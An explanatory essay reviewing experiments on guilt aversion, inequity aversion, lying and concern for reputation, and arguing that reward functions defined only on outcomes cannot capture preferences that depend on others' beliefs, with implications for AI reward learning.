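In the working paper, Attanasi and colleagues classify 26 per cent of the participants in B's role as guilt-averse. This proportion did not differ significantly with what was at stake for the person whom B might disappoint. Some participants responded even to a bystander's expectations.

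The formula for simple guilt can't account for that, because a bystander's payoff never falls short of what she expected. These participants seem to have cared about what somebody expected them to do, regardless of whose money was at stake. A taxi passenger like them would tip more because a friend sharing the cab expected her to, even if the driver expected nothing. B might have used the bystander's belief as a clue to what the affected player expected, so Attanasi and colleagues ran a further treatment in which B already knew the affected player's true belief, and the result held.

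They class fewer than 5 per cent of participants as inequity-averse, meaning willing to give up money to reduce the gap between their own payoff and someone else's. But their games gave participants little opportunity to act on this motive, because B could not make any two players' payoffs equal or change who was richest.

### Guilt against fairness

In most trust games, guilt and fairness are both reasons to share, because sharing meets the truster's expectations and also splits the money equally. Stringhi separated the two motives by doubling all of the truster's payoffs and leaving the trustee's unchanged.

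| What the players do | Trustee gets | Truster gets originally | Truster gets after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truster stays out | €4 | €4 | €8 |
| Truster trusts, trustee shares | €8 | €8 | €16 |
| Truster trusts, trustee grabs | €11 | €0 | €0 |

Suppose the trustee believes that the truster expects him to share with probability b. In the original game, she then expects 8b euros, so a guilt-averse trustee with guilt sensitivity θ shares if 8 > 11 − 8θb, which means θb must be above 0.375. After doubling, she expects 16b euros, and he shares if θb is above about 0.19. With the same beliefs, he now needs only half the guilt sensitivity to share, so guilt aversion predicts more sharing.

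Inequity aversion predicts less. Stringhi used the standard model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a player's utility is

own payoff − α × (the other player's lead) − β × (own lead)

A trustee with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4 shares in the original game, because sharing is worth 8 to him and grabbing is worth 11 − 0.4 × 11 = 6.6. When the truster's payoff doubles, sharing leaves the trustee 8 euros behind and is worth only 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 4 to him. Grabbing is still worth 6.6, so he grabs.

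The participants were 128 students at Bocconi University in Milan, 64 in each game. Each student played eight rounds, with a different partner each time. In the original game, trustees shared in 44.1 per cent of their choices and trusters trusted in 34.4 per cent. After doubling, the figures were 20.3 and 14.1 per cent. Stringhi (2026), the published version, concludes that inequity aversion explains the results.

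Guilt does not easily explain the fall in sharing, even though expectations of sharing fell too, because the sum that trustees thought trusters were expecting rose slightly. On average, trustees thought that trusters put the chance of sharing at 35 per cent in the original game and at 20 per cent after doubling, which implies expected sums of €2.80 (35 per cent of €8) and €3.20 (20 per cent of €16). The first round is better evidence, because nobody had yet learned anything from earlier partners. Trustees' estimates in that round imply that trusters expected about €3.00 in the original game and €4.70 after doubling, yet the rate of sharing was 16 per cent after doubling, compared with 44 per cent in the original game.

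Stringhi also asked participants what they would do in eight hypothetical versions of the game with different payoffs. The published paper classifies one of the 64 trustees as behaving like a guilt-averse person and nine like inequity-averse people. Attanasi and colleagues, by contrast, found many guilt-averse participants and few inequity-averse ones. The studies' designs probably explain much of the difference. Attanasi and colleagues varied expectations and gave participants little chance to make payoffs more equal. Stringhi varied payoffs, so a trustee could look guilt-averse only by giving up money for someone who would end up richer than he was.

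Doubling the payoffs strengthened both motives at once, so Stringhi's main result shows which motive was stronger when the truster was better off, not that guilt was absent. Trustees who thought trusters expected more were still more likely to share, with a correlation of 0.45. Either guilt or false consensus could explain this correlation, and Stringhi says the experiment was not well suited to distinguishing them.

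Earlier experiments also give mixed evidence on how trustees behave when trusters have more to lose. In Charness and Dufwenberg's data, trustees shared less often when staying out paid both players $7 than when it paid $5, although a truster who gives up $7 should expect more. But in a 2003 experiment by Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith, cited by Ellingsen and colleagues, trustees were much more likely to reward trust when the truster had given up an attractive alternative.

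### Changing expectations without changing the choice

Battigalli, Di Bartolomeo and Papa kept the dictator's options the same and varied only what the recipient had reason to expect. A random draw gave the dictator either all 40 tokens or 24 of them, and the recipient the other 16. The dictator could keep this division or change it to 20 each. The 24–16 division had a 75 per cent chance in some rounds and a 25 per cent chance in others. The recipient knew these odds but never learned which division had been drawn.

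Sharing costs the dictator 4 tokens when he holds 24 and 20 tokens when he holds 40. Recipients therefore thought sharing was more likely when the dictator was more likely to hold 24 tokens (48 per cent against 35), and dictators anticipated this (48 against 36). The experimenters could then compare dictators who faced the same choice but had different beliefs about what the recipient expected.

The experiment involved 384 students in Rome. When dictators held all 40 tokens, 42 per cent shared if expectations were high and 35 per cent if they were low (p = 0.070). When they held 24, the figures were 46 and 41 per cent (p = 0.133). Both differences are in the direction expected from guilt, but neither is significant at the 5 per cent level. They aren't trivial in size, though, since sharing was 5 to 7 points higher when second-order beliefs were about 12 points higher.

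Simple guilt predicts an effect only when the dictator holds all 40 tokens. If the recipient thinks sharing is equally likely whichever division the odds favour, she expects about 16 tokens on average when they favour the 24–16 division and about 10 when they don't. A dictator who keeps 24 leaves her with 16, so he hardly disappoints her in either case. A dictator who keeps all 40 leaves her about 16 short in the first case and 10 short in the second. The 7-point difference is therefore the fairer test of the formula.

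Among women who held all 40 tokens, 47 per cent shared when expectations were high and 35 per cent when they were low (p = 0.028). Among men, the figures were 39 and 35 per cent, which is not a significant difference. The experimenters had no prediction about gender and ran several such comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The cost of sharing had no significant effect either, which is consistent with inequity aversion. A dictator who holds 40 tokens pays 20 to remove a gap of 40, and one who holds 24 pays 4 to remove a gap of 8. Both pay half a token per token of inequality removed, so in Fehr and Schmidt's model a dictator shares in both cases if β is above 0.5 and in neither if it is lower. The result is also consistent with Stringhi's finding that trustees in Milan shared less when sharing would leave them with less than the other player, because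 these dictators could never end up with less.

### How strong the evidence is now

Many researchers have found that people who share think others expect them to, but false consensus could produce this pattern without any guilt. Experiments that change expectations while holding the choice fixed provide better evidence, and they show an average effect among strangers somewhere between zero and modest. Some people probably do act on what others expect. Attanasi and colleagues' figure of 26 per cent is the best available indication of how many, though their experiment drew participants' attention to expectations. Where payoffs are unequal, concern about inequality can easily outweigh guilt.

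The general claim that expectations matter is better supported than the formula for simple guilt. The formula gives no extra weight to expectations that a person has created by a promise, gives greedy expectations the same weight as modest ones, and leaves out what bystanders expect. The experiments give some reason to doubt each of these assumptions.

These experiments also cover a narrow range of situations. Attanasi and colleagues calculate that 77 per cent of the published experiments on guilt aversion in psychological games use the dictator game or the trust game. The participants in the experiments described here were mostly students, who played anonymously for small sums. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his co-authors, whom Attanasi and colleagues quote, define the typical cause of guilt as harming "a relationship partner". Someone who takes €11 from an unknown student in another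 room may behave quite differently towards a friend who is expecting him for dinner.

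## Do people give things up to be thought well of?

In the dictator games described so far, recipients knew that someone had money to divide. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators pay to keep the recipient from finding out. Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University each wrote down how to split $10 with another student in the room, who had come for a different task and had not heard of the game. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered each dictator $9 instead, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn there had been money to share.

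Eleven of the 40 took the $9. When the experimenters repeated the game with 21 new dictators, nine took it. Across both groups, 43 dictators had first decided to give something, and 17 of them left with the $9 instead.

### Why preferences over amounts can't explain leaving

A dictator who wants as much money as possible should stay and keep all $10. One who wants the recipient to have something can stay, keep $9 and give $1. Inequity aversion doesn't explain leaving either. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, where β is how much the dictator dislikes having more than the recipient, leaving is worth 9 − 9β. Staying and giving $1 is worth 9 − 8β, which is higher whenever β is above zero. If β is zero, keeping the $10 is best. The dictators who left must have cared about something besides the final amounts.

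Dana and colleagues suggest a version of the tipping formula in which the dictator loses θ for each dollar of difference between her gift and what she thinks the recipient expects. Suppose she thinks the recipient would expect $5.

| What the dictator does | Her utility if θ = 0.5 | Her utility if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all $10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Gives $5 | 5 | 5 |
| Takes $9 and leaves | **9** | **9** |

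If she had to stay, she would keep everything at θ = 0.5 and give half at θ = 1.5. If she can leave, she does so at any θ above 0.2, including both of these values. But 26 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give something stayed and gave it. They would have left if they had been giving only to meet an expectation of $5, so many of them probably also cared about the recipient's income.

People might also leave because they dislike the decision, or because they assume the experimenter wants them to accept the offer. To check, Dana and colleagues had 24 more dictators play a private version, in which any gift would reach the recipient with a note calling it an additional payment for the day's work. Dictators could still take $9 to avoid the decision, but only one did. The groups are small, but the difference between 9 out of 21 and 1 out of 24 is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). Thirteen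 of the 24 had chosen to give something, even though the recipient would never have known that it was a gift or who gave it.

It is less clear whether the dictators who left were avoiding guilt or the recipient's bad opinion. Recipients heard about the game only after the dictator had decided, so they had no earlier expectation for the dictator to disappoint. They could have formed one when they read the instructions, and they could certainly have thought badly of whoever kept the money, but leaving prevented both.

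Dana and colleagues compare leaving to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. They also describe a 1973 study by Samuel Gaertner, in which a caller whose voice suggested that he was African American told white Americans he had dialled a wrong number with his last dime. He then asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

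### Could it all be reputation?

Although being well thought of usually pays, the dictators who left had no future income to protect, because recipients never learned who their dictator was, could not retaliate and would not play again. The experimenters knew what each dictator chose even in the private version, so fear of what the experimenters might do later would not explain why people left one version and stayed in the other.

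A subtler objection is that people learn to guard their reputations in ordinary life and carry the habit into the laboratory. Dana and colleagues largely agree. They suggest that a concern for appearances is useful so often that people can't suppress it in the rare cases where it is useless. They cite the philosopher Jon Elster's observation that most people would not pick their noses in view of strangers on a passing train. This explains where the preference came from, but a dictator who has it still gives up a dollar with no prospect of getting it back. Even a utility function that counted all her future income would rank staying above leaving.

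### A lie that nobody can catch

People also give up money to avoid looking dishonest. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) asked students in Zurich to roll a die and report the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged the students to check that the die was fair by rolling it again, so nobody could infer the first roll from the number left showing.

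If everyone had been honest, 16.7 per cent of students would have reported each number. About 35 per cent reported the best number and 27 per cent the second best. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that 39 per cent were honest and about 20 per cent lied as much as they could. Others lied but claimed less than the full 5 francs, although nobody could have caught them either way.

A simple dislike of cheating doesn't explain these partial lies. If a person minds each franc of cheating less than he values the franc, he should claim all 5, and if he minds it more, he should tell the truth.

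Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016), in *Lies in Disguise*, a theoretical paper named after the experiment, propose that people dislike being thought to cheat. With payoffs in francs, the reporter's utility is

amount claimed − θ × (how much the audience thinks he overclaimed, on average)

Here θ measures how much the student minds being suspected of lying. His actual roll does not appear in the formula, so a student who truthfully reports a 5 suffers as much as one who lies and claims a 5.

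The theory's solution is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which the audience's suspicions are correct on average and nobody would gain by making a different report. Everyone being honest can't be an equilibrium, however large θ is. If all students told the truth, the audience would believe any report, so a student who had rolled a 2 could claim 5 francs without attracting suspicion.

Students also can't all claim 5 if θ is above 2. If they did, the audience would learn nothing from the claim and would think the true amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. The average is 2.5, so the audience would suspect each student of overclaiming by 2.5 francs. Claiming 5 would then be worth 5 − 2.5θ, which is negative when θ is above 2. A student would do better to claim nothing, which would raise no suspicion and be worth zero.

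When θ is above 2, people must therefore mix truth and lies in some way. In the equilibrium that Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg find most plausible, nobody claims less than he rolled, and any given false claim is equally likely to come from each of the lower rolls. For θ = 3, their formulas give these percentages:

| Francs claimed | If everyone is honest | In the model with θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 1.8 |
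| 1 | 16.7 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 17.9 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 37.5 |

When a student claims 5 francs, the audience suspects an overclaim of 1.67 francs on average, and 3 × 1.67 cancels out the 5 francs. For a claim of 4, the audience suspects 1.33, and 3 × 1.33 cancels out the 4. If more students claimed 5, suspicion of that claim would rise and they would do better to claim 4. So some students lie only partially, even though everyone has the same θ.

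The model's top two figures are close to the 35 and 27 per cent in the data. The fit is worse for the roll that pays nothing. Only honest students have an obvious reason to report that roll, and a sixth of them will get it. If 39 per cent of students are honest, about 6.5 per cent of all students should report it, but the model predicts 1.8 per cent. Some people probably dislike lying itself, a motive that Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg deliberately leave out to isolate the effect of suspicion.

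The match is also less impressive than it looks because the model has several equilibria, and Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg chose both the equilibrium and θ. For any θ of at least 1, everyone claiming nothing is another equilibrium, provided the audience would assume any higher claim was a lie. People do sometimes underclaim. In an experiment by Verena Utikal and Urs Fischbacher, which Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg cite, none of the nuns who took part reported either of the two best-paying numbers.

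Evidence on stakes gives the model more support. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payments in one version of their experiment and found much the same pattern of lying. In the model, tripling the payments triples both the gain from a claim and the loss from being suspected, so the equilibria don't change. If people instead minded each additional franc of cheating more than the last, they would tell smaller lies when each step on the die was worth more.

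### When the experimenter can see the roll

Suppose the audience sees both the roll and the report, but the payment still depends only on the report. The audience then knows how much a student overclaimed. Under Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's formula, anyone with θ above 1 tells the truth and anyone with θ below 1 claims the maximum. No one tells a partial lie, because claiming less than the maximum no longer makes a lie more believable.

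*Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) tested this with a similar game in which participants drew a number and were paid according to the number they reported. More of them told partial lies when the experimenter could not check what they had drawn than when the experimenter could. Partial lies also became more common when the highest-paying number was less likely to be drawn, which makes a claim to have drawn it more suspicious.

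Payment depended only on the report in both versions, so a utility function over payments would predict the same reports in each. But information that arrived after the last decision changed what people did, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg's theory of blame allows.

Other experiments point the same way. In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox let trustees betray a truster in two situations with identical monetary payoffs, and more of them did so when the truster would not find out. In a 2009 experiment by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim, a computer sometimes replaced the dictator's choice with a lopsided division. Recipients knew how likely this was but saw only the amount they got. When the computer was more likely to intervene, more dictators gave exactly the small amount it might have imposed. When that amount was $1 instead of nothing, they tended to give $1. A dictator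 who cared only about money would have given nothing in both cases, so those who gave $1 were giving up money to make their choice look like the computer's.

One of Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's treatments is harder to explain by a concern for what others think. Students took their winnings from an envelope of coins, sealed the rest in a second envelope and dropped it in a box by the door, so the experimenters couldn't tell how much each student had taken. If people lie less only because someone may suspect them, they should all have taken the full 5 francs. Lying rose only slightly, and Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg describe the increase as not significant.

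They reply first that other experiments do find sizeable effects of anonymity. In one, by Julian Conrads and Sebastian Lotz, people reported four coin flips and told the most profitable lie more often when reporting was more anonymous. Their second reply is that people may also be their own audience, avoiding reports that would look suspicious if anyone saw them. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also favour the idea that people want to keep a good opinion of themselves. This second reply may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because removing the real audience leaves the imagined one in place. If it is true, some of what looks like people's concern for others' opinions is concern for their opinion of themselves.

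### What people will pay for publicity

Whether someone pays a dollar for an image shows only whether it is worth more or less than a dollar to them. To estimate its value more fully, researchers need to ask people directly how much they would pay to have their actions made public or kept private, because people's good deeds are a poor guide to whether they enjoy being watched. For example, the dictator with θ = 1.5 gives half her money away, but would be better off by 4 if she could leave with $9. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, argue more generally that economists can't straightforwardly infer from people's choices what makes them better off when choosing itself causes guilt or pride.

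In *The Welfare Effects of Pride and Shame* (2022), Luigi Butera, Robert Metcalfe, William Morrison and Dmitry Taubinsky developed a way to measure what people will give up to be thought well of. Their field experiment looked at how often YMCA members went to the gym, and in other experiments people earned points for charity by working at a task. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis of the charity experiments and found two minor coding errors that did not overturn any conclusion.

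Before starting the charity task, participants answered 18 questions about what they would pay, or would have to receive, for others to learn their score. Each question covered a different range of scores, starting with 0–100 points. The experimenters used the answers to decide whether to reveal the actual score, and the procedure gave participants a reason to answer truthfully. Fries reports a curve relating price to score for each group, and the last three columns below come from those curves.

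| Group | Average score without publicity | Score at which publicity is worth nothing | Value of publicising the average score | Value of publicising a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 808 | about 540 | +$0.28 | −$0.73 |
| Berkeley students in a laboratory | 990 | about 980 | +$0.03 | −$3.33 |
| Boston University students in a class | 816 | about 1,480 | −$2.40 | −$5.08 |

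Publicity made people in all three groups work harder, raising scores by about 13 or 14 per cent. But a typical online participant would pay a little for others to see an average score, while a typical Boston student would pay $2.40 to hide one. An observer who saw only the extra effort could easily conclude that both groups liked the publicity.

The Boston students may have cared more because their audience was a class. That would also make their prices harder to interpret, since some of the $2.40 may be the value of classmates' future goodwill. Studies like this one are better than anonymous experiments at showing how much opinions matter in settings that resemble everyday life, but worse at showing that people care about opinions for their own sake.

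A curve fitted to a whole group also hides differences between its members. When Fries fitted a curve for each participant, some wanted publicity more as their score rose, while others gave the same price for every score. The prices might also change if an organisation began publishing everyone's results. If people judge a score against the average, and publicity raises the average, a score that used to be admired may become embarrassing.

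### Guilt compared with shame

Psychologists often distinguish guilt, which people can feel about a wrong that nobody else knows of, from shame, which depends on being devalued by others. Some researchers have proposed that societies rely on these emotions to different degrees. Molho, Soraperra and colleagues tested this in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (2025) by having 7,978 people choose between a selfish and a generous division of money with a stranger.

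Some participants chose in private, knowing what each option would give the other person. Others could find this out for free or choose without knowing. In a third condition, participants had full information, but their choices were published online for other participants to see.

Dolan (2025) reports in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* that 60 per cent of people chose the generous option when they had full information, compared with 41 per cent when they could avoid that information. People who scored higher on a guilt questionnaire responded more strongly to the information. Publishing the choices made almost no difference, even among people prone to shame or in countries that put more weight on shame.

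Guilt in this study is broader than simple guilt. The experimenters varied what the chooser knew about the consequences, not what the recipient expected. A person who avoids learning the consequences so that she won't feel bad is protecting her own beliefs about what she is doing. The result is good evidence that beliefs affect generosity, but it doesn't show that people were trying to meet the recipient's expectations.

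The publicity was also weak. Dolan notes that participants appeared under pseudonyms, so readers could judge the choice but not connect it to anyone they knew. Summarizing the study in *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, Molho (2025) says that audiences able to track and act on a person's reputation might have a much stronger effect. She also cites a meta-analysis that found a small positive association between being observed and acting generously.

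A smaller experiment suggests that being identifiable affects how much some people give. In *What's Behind Image?*, Regner (2021) varied whether people had an excuse for being selfish and whether a third person learned what they gave. Guilt-prone people gave more in the ordinary version but not when they had an excuse. Shame-prone people gave more when their choice was public and the observer could identify them.

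Anonymity alone can't explain why publicity had so little effect in the 20 countries, because Dana and colleagues' dictators were also anonymous and a third of them paid to avoid their audience. Their audience was the person who stood to lose the money, whereas the online readers were bystanders, and people may care more about being judged by someone they have let down. Leaving also spared the dictators from refusing anyone, while participants in the 20 countries could satisfy their readers only by giving money away.

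## Can a reward defined on outcomes express these preferences?

Some people in these experiments treated the same sums of money differently depending on what somebody else would know or expect. A reward that depends only on outcomes can't represent that difference. Researchers still define rewards this way. For example, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines a reward as a function r that gives each outcome a number, however the outcome came about, and the learner infers r from choices.

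Suppose a person strictly prefers outcome A to outcome B when others hold one set of beliefs, and B to A when others hold a different set. A reward r defined on outcomes would need r(A) > r(B) to fit the first preference and r(B) > r(A) to fit the second. These conditions contradict each other, so no such r fits this person's preferences.

The argument assumes nothing about r except its inputs, so a larger neural network would not help. It also applies to motives other than guilt. Battigalli and Dufwenberg retell an example from Matthew Rabin's 1993 paper on reciprocity, in which Ann prefers opera, Bob prefers boxing, and each decides where to go without consulting the other. If they meet, the one who likes the event more gets 1 and the other gets ½. If they miss each other, both get 0. Suppose Bob goes to the boxing. Ann's choice is then between the same two outcomes whatever Bob expected,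 but her preference can depend on what she thinks he expected. If she thinks he expected her at the boxing, he was being kind, and she would rather join him. If she thinks he expected her at the opera, he chose to leave her with nothing, and she may prefer to stay at the opera and leave him with nothing too.

*Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) generalizes this point. It defines utility on lists of true statements in some language, so a player can prefer one state of the world to another only if the language can describe the difference. A language that describes only the players' moves gives ordinary game theory. In the paper's example, Bob wants his marriage proposal to surprise Alice. If she isn't expecting it, proposing is worth 1 to him and waiting is worth 0. If she is expecting it, the values are reversed. Similarly, a reward model can score two situations differently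 only if its input differs between them. A designer could redefine the outcomes as "a surprise proposal" and "an expected proposal", but that adds Alice's belief to the input, which the next section considers. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) makes a similar point about a model that infers people's social motives from an outcome-based utility. To infer guilt aversion, the model would need to include what each person believes the others believe.

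The argument matters only if real people's preferences reverse. Attanasi and Nagel (2008), in *A Survey of Psychological Games*, point out that a trustee who cares only about money and inequality should make the same choice whatever he thinks the truster expects. Trustees' sharing is linked to their guesses about what the truster expects, but because of false consensus, this is only weak evidence against that prediction. Better evidence of a reversal comes from the dictators who paid a dollar to leave but hardly ever did so in the private version.

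### A gift that should be a surprise

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti opened their 1989 paper with a simpler case, which Dufwenberg and Patel reproduce in *Introduction to Special Issue on Psychological Game Theory*. A woman can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him. If he expects flowers with probability p, her payoff is 1 − p from sending flowers and p from sending chocolates.

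If she settles on flowers and he knows her well enough to expect them, p is 1. Flowers are then worth 0 and chocolates are worth 1, so she would switch. If she settles on chocolates, she would switch to flowers for the same reason. Under the general definition of equilibrium that *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) gives for psychological games, the only equilibrium is for her to send each gift half the time. He then thinks the two equally likely, so each is worth ½ to her.

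Suppose instead that she gets a fixed payoff from each gift, f for flowers and c for chocolates. If f is at least as large as c, she can send flowers every time and never do better by switching, whatever he expects. Otherwise, the same is true of chocolates. So with fixed payoffs there is always at least one gift she could settle on, while in the original problem there is none. Making f and c equal doesn't solve this, because it allows her to send flowers every year as well as to alternate at random.

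She sends flowers half the time, so a reward model trained on her gifts with the Bradley–Terry formula would give both gifts the same score, as if she didn't care which she sent. An assistant that bought presents according to those scores could send flowers every year without losing any reward, and he would soon stop being surprised.

### What a fitted model predicts

An outcome-based model fitted to all of Tipper's rides made her look almost indifferent between the two tips. The trust game shows what happens when someone relies on such a model. If the truster thinks the trustee will share with probability q, she expects 10q. For a trustee with θ = 1, sharing is worth 10 and grabbing is worth 14 − 10q, so the advantage of sharing is

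10 − (14 − 10q) = 10q − 4

Suppose q is 0.9 for half the trusters and 0.1 for the other half, and trustees know which kind they face. A truster with q = 0.1 would rather stay out, so suppose also that the experimenter removes that option. If trustees choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the results are as follows.

| Trusters | Advantage of sharing | Trustees who share | Model's prediction |
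|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 | +5 | 99.3% | 52.0% |
| q = 0.1 | −3 | 4.7% | 52.0% |
| Both groups together | | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The best-fitting gap between the model's two scores is ln(0.520/0.480), or about 0.08.

If a developer tested this model on new data from the same mixture, its prediction that 52 per cent of people share would match the data. It would predict individual choices correctly only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a model given q, but the developer might easily conclude that people are inconsistent.

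The error is obvious when the model is used where every truster has q = 0.1. It predicts that 520 out of 1,000 trustees will share, but only about 47 do. An assistant that picked the higher-scoring option for the trustees would always share, and this would harm them. Each trustee would get 10, when grabbing would have been worth 13 to him even after subtracting his guilt.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives a general analysis of choices that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything missing from the model's input. It proves that the standard fitting method then ranks options by a voting rule called Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives a similar result for an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward function flexible enough to fit any scores.

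The Borda count ranks an option by how often it beats the others. No option can win more than 100 per cent of the time, so a very strong preference counts for hardly more than a fairly strong one. If only 40 per cent of trusters have q = 0.9, sharing is still better for trustees on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2. But trustees share only 43 per cent of the time, so grabbing gets the higher score from the model.

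One remedy is to learn several reward functions instead of one. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) tests this on artificial choices that depend on a hidden variable with two equally likely values. An existing method, B-REx, mostly learned the preferences tied to one value and missed the others. The proposed method learns a set of reward functions, then uses a small batch of choices from one group to pick the function that suits it. Applying this to the trustees would require finding a batch of choices in which the trusters all had the same expectation, and finding out what each new truster expects before choosing a function.

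### What the theorems about reward cover

Computer scientists have also proved limits on what rewards can express, but for a different reason. They start from Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on what is happening now. They considered three ways a designer can define a task: listing the acceptable policies (rules that give an action for every state), ranking policies, or ranking trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each of the three, they proved that there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

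In one example from Abel and colleagues, an agent has the same two actions available in each of two states and should take a different action in each. It can do this in two ways. If a reward makes both ways optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. Taking the same action in both states is therefore optimal too, which is what the designer wanted to rule out. Such tasks are not especially rare. When Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, nearly every condition they tried included some sets that no reward could express. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

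Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They consider preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. If these satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, some utility function u represents them. One of the four, independence, says that a person who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. For a Markov reward to exist, preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of u, it says that for any step t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all histories A and B,

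u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

So putting the same step before two histories can weaken a preference between them but can't reverse it. The two-state task breaks this rule because the agent's first action determines which action is better next.

Tipper's preferences also reverse, but they depend on the driver's expectation rather than the agent's first action. A designer can fix the two-state task by letting the reward depend on the first action, because that action is part of the history. But two taxi rides can have identical histories even though the drivers expect different tips, and a reward based on the whole history would then score them the same. Tipper's preferences over tips satisfy the axioms for any given expectation, but the reward's input omits that expectation. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does, so a designer who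 somehow knew each driver's expectation could use it to calculate the agent's reward.

Another of Abel and colleagues' theorems is closer to Tipper's case. They show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Similarly, one set of scores fits Tipper's rides with drivers who expect $5 and another fits her rides with drivers who expect $10, but no set fits both. But the theorem's environments differ in where actions lead, whereas a $10 tip has the same material result in either cab.

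The surprise gift violates the independence axiom if the man learns the woman's habits. If she sends flowers with probability p and he knows it, her average utility is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). That is 0 if she always sends the same gift and ½ if she sends each gift half the time. Independence implies that someone indifferent between two options is also indifferent between either of them and a random mixture, but she strictly prefers the mixture. Her utility depends on her whole policy, because that policy determines what he expects. People who train agents may have similar preferences. Abel and colleagues cite work by James MacGlashan and others, who found that the rewards people give a learning agent tend to depend on its entire policy as well as on what it has just done.

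Later work looks beyond Markov rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including logical formulas about sequences of events and rewards that keep track of selected facts about the past. They argue that none is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques. Even an arbitrary function of trajectories, which is generally too hard to optimise, would give two rides with the same trajectory the same value. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that expressivity is only one consideration, and that the history of rewards has had more to do with computational convenience.

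### When an outcome-based reward is good enough

An outcome-based reward can work well if the relevant beliefs are the same in training and in use. If every truster has q = 0.9, a gap of 5 reproduces the trustees' choices exactly, and it will continue to do so while q stays at 0.9.

An outcome-based model can work even when trusters' beliefs vary, provided that trustees can't tell which trusters hold which beliefs. Suppose trustees know only that half the trusters have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.1. They act on the average, 0.5, so the advantage of sharing is 1 in every case. About 73 per cent share with each group, and an outcome-based model fits this perfectly. Only the trustee's second-order belief has to stay the same. The 52 per cent model failed because trustees knew something about each truster that the model was not given.

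An outcome-based reward may also be enough to identify the preferred option if beliefs affect only the strength of a preference. For a trustee with θ = 0.3, the advantage of sharing is 3q − 4, which is negative for every q, so a model that scores grabbing higher will always rank his options correctly. It will still mispredict how often he shares, because he shares 21 per cent of the time when q is 0.9 and 2 per cent when q is 0.1.

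A developer who records only outcomes can't easily check whether beliefs have stayed the same, and using the model may change them. Suppose someone publishes the prediction that 52 per cent of trustees share, all the trusters believe it, and the trustees know that they do. Then q is 0.52 for everyone, the advantage of sharing is 1.2, and 77 per cent share. If trusters hear about that result, 98 per cent share the next time. If the published figure had been 30 per cent, sharing would have fallen to 27 per cent and then to 21 per cent.

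## Does adding beliefs to the state solve the problem?

An outcome-based reward fails for Tipper because its input leaves out the driver's expectation. A designer can add it by using a belief-augmented state, which is a description of the situation that includes people's beliefs as variables. If the state contains both the tip t and the driver's expectation τ, a reward can equal Tipper's utility exactly and so express her preference. The designer still has to find τ and work out what happens to it once an AI system starts acting on the reward.

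### When beliefs follow from events

The reward doesn't need beliefs as an input when the history of events determines them. Suppose every driver expects $10 from a passenger with heavy luggage and $5 from anyone else. A reward that depends only on the luggage and the tip then matches Tipper's utility on every ride. More generally, if a person's belief is b = B(h), where h is the history of events and B is a fixed function, then any reward R(h, b) equals R(h, B(h)), which depends on h alone.

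Planning researchers already include beliefs in the state. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes a 2021 model by Miura and Zilberstein in which a robot's reward depends on what a person watching it believes about, say, its destination. The model assumes that she knows roughly how a robot would behave for each destination and updates her probabilities accordingly. For example, suppose she thinks a robot bound for the kitchen turns left 90 per cent of the time and one bound for the office 30 per cent. If she starts at even odds, a left turn makes her 75 per cent sure of the kitchen. Because she updates by a fixed rule, the robot's position and her belief together can serve as the state in an ordinary planning problem.

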